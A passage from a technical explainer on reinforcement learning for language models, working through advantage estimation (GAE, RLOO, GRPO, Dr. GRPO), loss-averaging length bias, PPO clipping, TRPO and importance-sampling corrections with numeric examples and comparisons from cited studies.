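For example, a three-token completion might receive a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The value function predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.6 before the third. No reward remains after the last token, so the value there is 0.

δ₁ = 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
δ₂ = 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
δ₃ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4

A completion that hits the length limit is cut off before it ends, so Shen and colleagues use the value function's prediction at that point instead of 0. This isn't necessary if the code has already given the completion a fixed penalty for running too long.

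### Generalised advantage estimation

The code could credit the first token in this example in several reasonable ways. It could use δ₁ alone, which gives 0.3 and relies entirely on the prediction of 0.5 being right. It could look two tokens ahead, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and relies on the prediction of 0.6. Or it could wait for the actual reward, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, the same as 1 − 0.2. The last estimate doesn't depend on any later prediction, but it includes all the luck in the later tokens.

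Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues propose, averages all these estimates. Let A⁽ᵏ⁾ be the estimate that looks k tokens ahead, that is, the sum of the next k differences. Each further step gets λ times the weight of the one before, where λ is between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = (1 − λ) × (A⁽¹⁾ + λA⁽²⁾ + λ²A⁽³⁾ + …)

The difference δₜ₊ₗ, which lies l tokens ahead, appears in every estimate that looks further than l tokens. Its total weight is therefore (1 − λ) × (λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + …), which equals λˡ. The average simplifies to

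Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(With a discount factor, γλ replaces λ.) The code works backwards from the end of the completion, using Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁. For the three tokens and λ = 0.95,

A₃ = 0.4
A₂ = 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.48
A₁ = 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.756

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

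The choice of λ trades noise against bias. Writing out the first token's advantage in terms of the reward and the predictions shows how:

A₁ = λ²R + (1 − λ)V(s₂) + λ(1 − λ)V(s₃) − V(s₁)

The last term, V(s₁), is an ordinary baseline. It doesn't depend on the token the policy chose, so an error in it adds noise but no bias. V(s₂) and V(s₃) do depend on that token, so errors in them can bias the estimate. Suppose the value function overrates by 0.4 every answer that opens with "Certainly", and the mistake disappears after the next token. At λ = 0, the opening token gets 0.4 of undeserved credit. At λ = 0.95 it gets 0.02, and at λ = 1 it gets none. But a lower λ reduces noise, because it gives less weight to the actual reward, which depends on every token that follows. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because more samples average out noise but not bias.

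The same λ has a very different effect on a long answer. At λ = 0.95, differences more than about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens away count for little. In a 500-token answer, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 8 × 10⁻¹² in the first token's advantage, and the rest comes from the value function's predictions. This small weight is harmless if the value function is accurate, because its predictions then carry information about the final reward back to the early tokens. Otherwise, the early tokens' advantages mostly reflect the value function's errors. For example, if it keeps overrating answers that open with "Certainly" all the way to the last token, almost all of the 0.4 error reaches the opening token's advantage.

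Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on CartPole and on simulated robots that learned to walk or stand up. Values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 gave poor results because of its bias. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. The robotics results don't show which value is best for RLHF, where the only reward apart from the penalty comes at the end of the response and the policy starts out competent.

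### Leave-one-out and group averages

For each completion, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the prompt's other completions as the baseline. With k completions,

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF. Each completion is an independent sample, so the baseline doesn't depend on the completion whose score it is subtracted from, and the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

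Suppose four completions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and each completion's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. For the best completion, the other scores average 0, so its advantage is 2. For the second, they average (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.33, so its advantage is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

A seemingly simpler baseline is the average of all four scores, which includes the completion's own score. Including it is harmless here because it only shrinks every advantage by the factor (k − 1)/k, or 3/4 for four completions. The average gradient keeps its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for its smaller size.

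Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes a step further and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

| Score | Score minus group average | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.34 |

The standard deviation here is √1.25 = 1.12. Some programs, including Lambert's example code, divide by k − 1 instead of k, which gives a standard deviation of 1.29 and GRPO advantages of 1.16 and 0.39.

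ReMax generates one extra completion by always picking the most likely token, and uses that completion's reward as the baseline. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient. This baseline is a weighted average of the rewards, with more weight on completions whose log-probability has a larger gradient. The paper reports better accuracy with it than with the standard baselines when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In its analysis, RLOO and ReMax satisfy the condition for an unbiased gradient, while PPO and GRPO don't.

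### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's update insensitive to the scale of the rewards, so a developer can change the reward model without retuning the learning rate. But it also discards information about how far apart the scores are. If four completions score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, their standard deviation is 0.0071, so GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.41 and the last −1.41. These are larger in magnitude than the advantages of the best and worst completions in the previous example, where the scores ranged from 2 to −1. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it gives 0.013 and −0.013.

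Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3 points means that 95% of people would prefer the better answer. A gap of 0.02 means 50.5%, which is almost a coin toss, and a single comma could easily cause it. GRPO nevertheless updates the policy as strongly as it would for a real difference in quality. Pairwise comparisons determine the differences between scores for the same prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of those differences, one of the few things about the scores that has a clear meaning. Most code adds a small constant to the standard deviation, such as 0.0001 in Lambert's example, but this only prevents division by zero and has little effect on a spread of 0.007.

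With checkable answers, if every completion in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. Reward-model scores almost never tie exactly, so equally good answers still get slightly different scores. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which can make the advantages from this noise as large as those from real differences in quality.

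The division also changes how much different prompts count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right have a small standard deviation and therefore gain weight. Suppose a program marks eight completions as right (1) or wrong (0):

| Group | Advantages after subtracting the average | GRPO advantages |
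|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |

*What Broke & Why* says that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided, which is true of the single odd answer but not of the group as a whole. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 8 in the evenly split group and 5.3 in each lopsided group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. The division therefore raises a lopsided group's total from 44% of the even group's to 66%.

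*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the bias exactly. If p is the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, the ordinary policy gradient raises the average of p over all prompts. With large groups, GRPO instead raises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p). Improving from 1% to 11% on a prompt, or from 89% to 99%, therefore counts 2.4 times as much as improving from 50% to 60%.

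### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It leaves out the division, so the advantage is the score minus the group's average. This equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by the constant (k − 1)/k. Dr. GRPO also changes how the code averages the loss over tokens.

Lambert points out that leaving out the division reduces the weight of questions on which only a few completions succeed, and the policy may have the most to learn from these. Under GRPO, a lone right answer in the table counts 2.65 times as much as a right answer in an evenly split group, but under Dr. GRPO it counts only 1.75 times as much. Leaving out the division also makes the updates depend on the scale of the rewards, as they do in RLOO.

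A compromise is to divide every prompt's centred scores by the standard deviation across the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. If a batch contained only the two groups of four completions above, the standard deviation of the centred scores would be 0.79. The clear winner would get 1.90 and the winner of the near-tie 0.013. This removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps large gaps larger than tiny ones.

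Near-ties make the argument against dividing by the spread of scores within each group stronger for learned rewards than for checkable ones. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because a reward model may spread its scores more widely on some kinds of prompt for reasons unrelated to quality, and without the division those prompts dominate the batch.

### One action or many

RLOO and GRPO treat the whole answer as one action with one advantage, which the code copies to every token. PPO treats each token as an action with its own advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating tokens as separate actions is unnecessary in RLHF, because the reward model scores only finished answers.

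A single reward for a whole answer doesn't mean that every token contributed equally. RLOO and GRPO share REINFORCE's weakness of penalising every token in an answer for one false sentence. An accurate value function would predict a lower score once the false sentence appeared, and GAE would assign most of the penalty to the tokens around it. Whether PPO achieves this depends on how well its value function has learned to recognise such sentences partway through an answer.

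The two views also distribute the KL penalty differently. PPO penalizes each token for its own log ratio. RLOO adds up the log ratios and subtracts the total from the completion's reward, so one very unusual token lowers the advantage of every other token in the completion. GRPO usually keeps the penalty out of the advantage and adds it to the loss token by token, which has the problems described under "In the reward or in the loss".

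If a program or a model scores each step of a solution, GRPO can normalise these scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow. This gives different parts of an answer different advantages without a value function, but it needs reliable scores for unfinished answers.

### How averaging the loss favours some lengths

The policy gradient adds up a term for every token in an answer. Training code usually averages these terms instead, and the way it averages determines how much each token counts. For example, a batch might contain two bad answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both with an advantage of −1, when the length limit is 2,000 tokens.

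| Method | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total weight, short answer | Total weight, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Divide each answer's sum by the length limit, then average across answers | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

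Standard GRPO uses the first method, so each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. A phrase that leads to another thousand tokens of rambling is penalized less than one that leads to a quick wrong answer, so the policy learns to make its bad answers longer. Among good answers, short ones get stronger reinforcement. Liu and colleagues noticed this bias in training on mathematics, and argue that it caused part of the growth in answer length that other researchers had taken as a sign of improving reasoning. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and the models reasoned about as well while using fewer tokens.

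The same arithmetic applies when a reward model scores the answers instead of a check for correctness. Some completions in every group score below average, and the first method gives long ones the same total penalty as short ones with the same score, so each token in a long completion is penalized less. Reward models that overrate long answers separately push the language model toward longer answers.

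The second method, which the GRPO variant DAPO uses, and the third, from Dr. GRPO, treat all tokens equally. Long answers therefore have more influence on the update, which can make it noisier. Only the third method matches the policy gradient exactly, apart from a constant factor, because it divides by the length limit, which doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that don't divide by each answer's length.

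Liu and colleagues checked several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the same bias in all of them. The code divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Lambert adds that tokens' weights can change again when code splits a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and adds up their gradients. If the code averages each piece separately, a token's weight depends on which other answers are in the same piece.

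### How many completions per prompt

More completions give a more accurate baseline, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², RLOO's advantages with k completions have variance σ² × k/(k − 1). If the expected reward were known exactly and used as the baseline, the variance would be σ². RLOO's variance is 100% higher than that with two completions, 33% higher with four, 14% higher with eight, and 7% higher with sixteen.

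Sampling more completions per prompt need not increase the total number of completions. A batch of 1,024 completions can hold one for each of 1,024 prompts or sixteen for each of 64 prompts. The second arrangement gives better baselines but covers fewer prompts, and the policy tends to learn similar things from completions of the same prompt.

Larger groups also help when rewards are checkable. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all completions in a group of four get the same reward 66% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing to the update. This happens 43% of the time with eight completions and 19% with sixteen. Reward-model scores seldom tie, so smaller groups can work in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues got nearly the same average win rate with two completions (61.3%) as with four (61.9%).

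### What the comparisons found

PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF when Ahmadian and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, but they suspected it solved a problem language models don't have. PPO's designers wanted to reduce noise in the policy gradients of agents that start from random weights. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less noisy.

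They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to hold helpful and harmless conversations. On each task, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the reference summaries or with the replies people had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
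|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four completions | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two completions | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average of rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE with a single running average as its baseline did at least as well as the token-level method, which had to train a network to supply its baseline. A separate test on Llama compared PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction, so relying more on the value function's predictions made training worse. This would be expected if the predictions contained errors that lasted through much of an answer.

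They also added random noise to the rewards and compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best completion in each group and discards the rest. At the two higher noise levels, RAFT's reward dropped much more than RLOO's. Noise can raise one completion's score enough to make it the only one in its group that RAFT learns from, while RLOO spreads the update over all of them.

PPO's result on Llama probably makes it look weaker than it is. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four completions. The run seems to have settled on very short answers, which better settings might have prevented. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't check GPT-4's judgements against people's or study what happens when a policy exploits its reward model. There is good evidence that a simpler method can match PPO, but the size of the simpler method's advantage is uncertain.

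Later studies have mostly used problems with checkable answers and have tested the components of GRPO instead of PPO. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems with eight completions per problem. They removed one component at a time and measured average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

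| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| GRPO without clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO with only the positive advantages | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Raw rewards, no baseline or clipping | 22.6 | 30.9 |

Clipping, the subject of the next section, made little difference. Removing the baseline mattered more and left the larger model worse than before training. Ignoring below-average answers also hurt, especially for the smaller model, which suggests that much of the learning came from making bad answers less likely. On a third model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, all these variants scored between 19.0 and 20.2. The models were small and the answers short, so larger runs may behave differently.

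*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO and RLOO by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. Both runs used sixteen completions per problem and one update per batch, so the methods differed only in their advantages. After 768 updates, the model trained with GRPO solved 40.6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and the one trained with RLOO solved 41.0%. Given sixteen attempts, the GRPO model solved 57.6% and the RLOO model 58.8%.

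Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passed, instead of giving 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise, sped up early progress under GRPO but much less under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division enlarged small differences between partly working programs. The faster start brought no lasting benefit, because passing more tests often didn't mean that a program was closer to being correct.

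None of these studies tested GRPO's division with a learned reward, where near-ties should make it most harmful. But DeepSeek used GRPO for general requests as well as mathematics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences, so the division evidently doesn't prevent useful training. Until someone runs the comparison, RLOO or batch-wide scaling is the more cautious choice for RLHF. Neither can correct a reward model that ranks two answers in the wrong order, a problem discussed under "Telling real improvement from a higher score".

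### When a value function is worth its cost

A value function takes up memory, and Lambert notes that researchers haven't established the best way to build one from a language model. For answers of a few hundred tokens with one score at the end, the results of Ahmadian and colleagues give little reason to accept these drawbacks.

A value function becomes more useful when each completion takes a lot of time or compute. If an agent spends an hour using software tools on a task, repeating the task sixteen times may be impractical, and some tasks can't restart from the same state at all. A value function can supply a baseline for a single attempt, using what it has learned from other tasks. In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, a value function also always helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to stand up, compared with a baseline that depended only on the time step.

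Value functions may also help when a long output contains a few decisive steps, or when rewards arrive along the way. Ahmadian and colleagues list not testing intermediate rewards as a limitation of their study. Yang and colleagues report that a critic can still help with very long chains of reasoning. But with λ = 0.95, early tokens depend most on the value function's predictions when outputs are long, so a developer who adds a value function for this purpose should try λ at or very near 1 first.

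## Limiting the size of each update

The advantages determine which tokens should become more or less likely, but not by how much. In supervised learning, a step that is too large makes the model worse for a while, but the next examples come from the same dataset and correct it. In reinforcement learning, the damaged policy generates the next batch. If an oversized step makes the policy open every answer with a long apology, every completion in the next batch will open with one, so comparing them can't reveal that the apology lowers the score.

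Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, gives a simple example of how policy updates can leave an agent with little useful data. An agent moves between two states, A and B, and earns a reward of 1 per step for staying in A and 2 for staying in B. The ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Because the agent starts out spending 80% of its time in A, it mainly learns to stay there. The share of time it spends in B falls from 20% to about one ten-millionth before it learns to stay in B. Kakade computed these gradients exactly, but an agent learning from samples would almost never visit B and so would have almost no data showing that B is better.

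### The natural gradient and TRPO

The learning rate controls how far the weights move, but the same change in the weights can have different effects on behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and has one weight, the difference between their logits. Raising that weight from 0 to 1 raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. Raising it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a divergence of 0.0025 nats.

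Kakade's natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the divergence is approximately ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ. The direction that raises the reward fastest for a given divergence is F⁻¹∇J. In the two-answer example, F is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0 and 0.0066 at a weight of 5, so the natural gradient enlarges the step 38 times more at 5 than at 0. In Tetris, it improved the policy much faster than the ordinary gradient, which eventually caught up in a smaller version of the game. For a language model with 8 billion weights, F would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store.

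Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, studied how far a policy can move before the advantages measured under the old policy become misleading. They start from an exact formula:

J(π) = J(π_old) + Σ d(s) × Σ π(a|s) × A_old(s, a)

Here d(s) counts how often the new policy visits state s, which is unknown until that policy is run. The method, TRPO, uses the old policy's visit counts instead. For a language model, this assumes that the new policy writes the same beginnings of texts as the old one and differs only in the next token. The approximation correctly accounts for the first token on which the two policies disagree, but not for later disagreements. Its error is therefore small for small updates and grows with the square of the chance of disagreement.

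Schulman and colleagues prove that the true reward is at least the approximate reward minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so the bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, C is infinite and this version of the bound provides no guarantee.

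TRPO instead limits the average divergence between the old and new policies. In the robotics experiments, simulated robots learned to hop and walk with a limit of 0.01 nats, but never learned to move forward when trained using the natural gradient with a fixed step size. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved that limiting the average divergence also limits how much performance can drop in a single update.

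TRPO limits the divergence between one version of the policy and the next, so a policy can stay within the limit at every step and still end up far from the original model. The penalty described under "Keeping the model close to its starting point" measures the distance from the original model.

### Reusing completions

Generating completions takes much of the time in a run, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the completions come from a policy that no longer exists. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample. For a single token,

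E[A] under π = Σ π(a) × A(a)
= Σ π_old(a) × (π(a)/π_old(a)) × A(a)
= E[ρ × A] under π_old

where ρ = π(a)/π_old(a) is the probability ratio. Suppose the old policy chose between two tokens with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. If the advantages are +1 and −1, the weighted average over the old policy's samples is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, which equals the new policy's average of 0.6 − 0.4.

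The gradient of ρ × A is ρ × A × ∇log π. Before the first step on a batch, ρ is 1, so this is the ordinary policy gradient.

An exact correction for a whole completion would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 2% more likely, the product is about 20,000, and this completion could dominate the batch. PPO therefore uses a separate ratio for each token. This keeps the weights manageable but, like TRPO, doesn't correct for changes in the probability of the text before each token.

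### PPO's clipped objective

The average of ρ × A is a reliable guide only while the policies are close. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective keeps rising as the token's probability does, and a token that started at 1% could reach a ratio of 100. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed this incentive by changing the objective for each token to

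min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The objective is the smaller of the unclipped ratio times the advantage and the clipped ratio times the advantage.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token's ratio has reached 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped products are 1.3 and 1.2, and the objective is the smaller, 1.2. Raising the ratio further does not change the objective, so the gradient is zero and the token receives no more reinforcement from this batch. If the advantage is −1, the products are −1.3 and −1.2, and the objective is −1.3. This value still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the token's probability down. PPO can therefore still correct the increase in probability, which happened despite the negative advantage, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same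 weights.

| Ratio | Objective, A = +1 | Effect on the token | Objective, A = −1 | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | More likely | −0.8 | None |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | More likely | −1.0 | Less likely |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | None | −1.3 | Less likely |

Clipping applies only when a token's probability has already risen far enough with a positive advantage, or fallen far enough with a negative one. Unlike TRPO, PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps and lets the policy and value function share weights.

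Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result equaled 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No limit | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |

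Without a limit, the average score is negative because one robot ended up much worse than a random policy. These runs are a severe test of the objective because they take many gradient steps on each batch. The software split each batch of 2,048 time steps into groups of 64 and went through them all ten times, for a total of 320 gradient steps. Language-model training rarely takes more than a few per batch.

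### What clipping doesn't guarantee

Clipping is meant to keep the policy from changing too drastically in one update, but it can't ensure this, although Lambert writes that it does. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a limit on the divergence.

Clipping doesn't limit the size of the first gradient step on a batch, because every ratio starts at 1. If the learning rate is too high, that step alone can take a token's ratio from 1 to 3. Clipping then sets the token's gradient to zero, which stops that token from increasing the ratio further but doesn't bring the ratio back down. The gradients of other tokens keep changing the shared weights and can raise the ratio even more. Optimisers such as AdamW also keep applying momentum from earlier steps after the token's gradient becomes zero.

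PPO also computes and clips ratios only for the tokens that the old policy sampled. The update changes the probabilities of all the other tokens in the vocabulary too, but the ratios don't measure those changes.

### Learning rate, batch size and steps per batch

How far the policy moves on one batch of completions depends on several settings. The learning rate sets the length of each step. The number of steps depends on how many minibatches the software divides the batch into and how many times it goes through them. For example, 1,024 completions in minibatches of 256 give four steps per pass. Minibatches of 128 give eight noisier steps, which can move the policy about twice as far at the same learning rate. The clipping range ε determines when individual tokens stop contributing to the update.

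The effect of ε therefore depends on the learning rate. At a low learning rate, almost no ratio may reach 1.2, so clipping at that level has almost no effect. At a high rate, the ratios for most tokens may reach it within a few steps, and the remaining steps use only part of the batch. In their Atari experiments, Schulman and colleagues reduced the learning rate and ε together to zero over training.

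With one gradient step per batch, clipping never acts. The policy and the old policy are identical when the software computes the gradient, so every ratio is exactly 1, which lies inside the range for any ε. The gradient is

ρ × A × ∇log π = 1 × A × ∇log π

which is the plain policy gradient. The next step uses new completions and new ratios, which again start at 1. In such a run, PPO is an ordinary actor-critic method, GRPO is REINFORCE with group-based advantages, and changing ε has no effect. Splitting a batch to save memory and adding up the gradients before a single step still counts as one step.

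Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common. Tülu 3 used four update iterations per batch, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model. DAPO took 16 gradient steps per batch. Clipping therefore matters a great deal in some successful recipes and does nothing in others. Taking more steps lets the model learn more from each completion, which helps most when generation is slow, but every step after the first trains on completions from an earlier version of the model.

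This also limits what we can conclude from Carrino and colleagues' finding that small models learned mathematics slightly better without clipping. Their simplified method draws its completions from the current policy, so clipping has little to correct. The finding doesn't cover taking many unclipped steps on the same completions. Schulman and colleagues tried the equivalent on their robotics tasks with the plain policy gradient, without ratios, and got results similar to or worse than the −0.39 in the table. Carrino and colleagues also used answers that could be checked, whereas with a reward model, a sudden large step could also move the policy to text on which the scores are unreliable.

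### Rare tokens and the loss of entropy

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the policy's entropy because it repeatedly raises the probability of whatever has scored well. Some of this reduction is intended. But the policy can learn only from completions it produces, so if it becomes nearly deterministic too early, it stops producing alternatives that might have scored better. Its completions for the same prompt also become more alike, so comparing them teaches the policy less.

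PPO's symmetrical clipping contributes to the narrowing of the model's outputs because its upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. At ε = 0.2, PPO stops reinforcing a token that starts the update with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit never affects it.

DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Carrino and colleagues say the purpose is to increase exploration. The effect of the change compounds over batches. If a useful token's probability rose exactly to the limit on every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28. Reducing the lower limit as well would let unlikely tokens with negative advantages disappear faster, which would work against exploration.

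A higher limit matters only if training reaches it. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, so its updates often can. A developer who takes one step per batch and sees entropy falling would gain nothing from raising the limit, but could add an entropy bonus to the objective instead. Schulman and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.01 for Atari and left it out of the robotics comparison. The KL penalty against the reference model already includes such a bonus. RLHF runs usually keep this penalty, and those that do have less need for a higher limit than DAPO's mathematics runs, which did not use it.

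### Stale completions and mismatched software

The simplest loop generates a batch, updates the policy and only then generates the next batch. Completions vary in length, so most of the hardware sits idle until the longest one finishes. Lambert notes that reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer. When agents write software, some attempts finish in minutes while others last hours or days (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*).

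Many developers therefore run generation and training at the same time on separate processors, which is called asynchronous training. The trainer updates the weights and periodically sends them to the sampler, the copy of the policy that generates the completions. By the time a completion reaches the trainer, the policy may be several updates ahead of the version that generated it. If the sampler receives new weights partway through a completion, different parts of it come from different versions of the policy. *s³* (2026) describes a system for training groups of cooperating agents that accepts completions up to four updates old.

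The sampler and trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token even when they have the same weights. They usually run different software, each designed to be fast at its own task, and many samplers store numbers in fewer bits (quantisation). In *s³*, for example, the sampler used 8-bit weights for part of the work and the trainer used 16-bit ones. The order of additions also matters, because computers round intermediate results. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, a small difference can change which parts a token goes through.

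Developers can reduce the mismatch by using the same number format for generation and training, or by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to eliminate the mismatch entirely because generation would become too slow.

The mismatch adds a second ratio to the one in PPO. PPO's ratio compares the current policy with the old one, and careful implementations compute both probabilities in the trainer. The second ratio compares the old policy's probability in the trainer with its probability in the sampler. If a program uses the sampler's probability for the old policy instead of recalculating it in the trainer, the result is the product of the two ratios. This product can differ from 1 before any update, so clipping can affect the first gradient step. The rule that clipping has no effect with one gradient step per batch therefore holds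 only if both probabilities come from the trainer.

### Capping the ratio

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio but caps the ratio at a constant C:

weight = min(ρ, C)

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.03, and the sampler generated it with a probability of 0.003. The exact weight would be the ratio of the two, 10, which adds a lot of noise when such a token appears. With the cap C set to 2, as in the open-source program Open Instruct, the weight is 2. The cap reduces noise but introduces some bias. Unlike PPO's clipping, it limits only large weights and never removes a token from the update. Lambert reports that most major open-source training programs have adopted TIS, and that it matters more for long reasoning, where small differences accumulate over thousands of tokens. IcePop instead drops tokens whose ratios are extreme,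 by default below 0.5 or above 5.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025, uses a capped ratio in place of PPO's clipped objective. The gradient for each token is

clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A × ∇log π

and the software treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. Under PPO, a rare token that begins a useful line of reasoning can pass the limit after one step and then receive nothing more from that batch. CISPO keeps reinforcing it. The cap limits how much a stale sample counts, but it doesn't stop the token's probability from rising, so the learning rate and the number of steps alone must keep the update small.

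Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole completion. To stop this from growing or shrinking with length, it takes the geometric mean:

ρ = (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/length)

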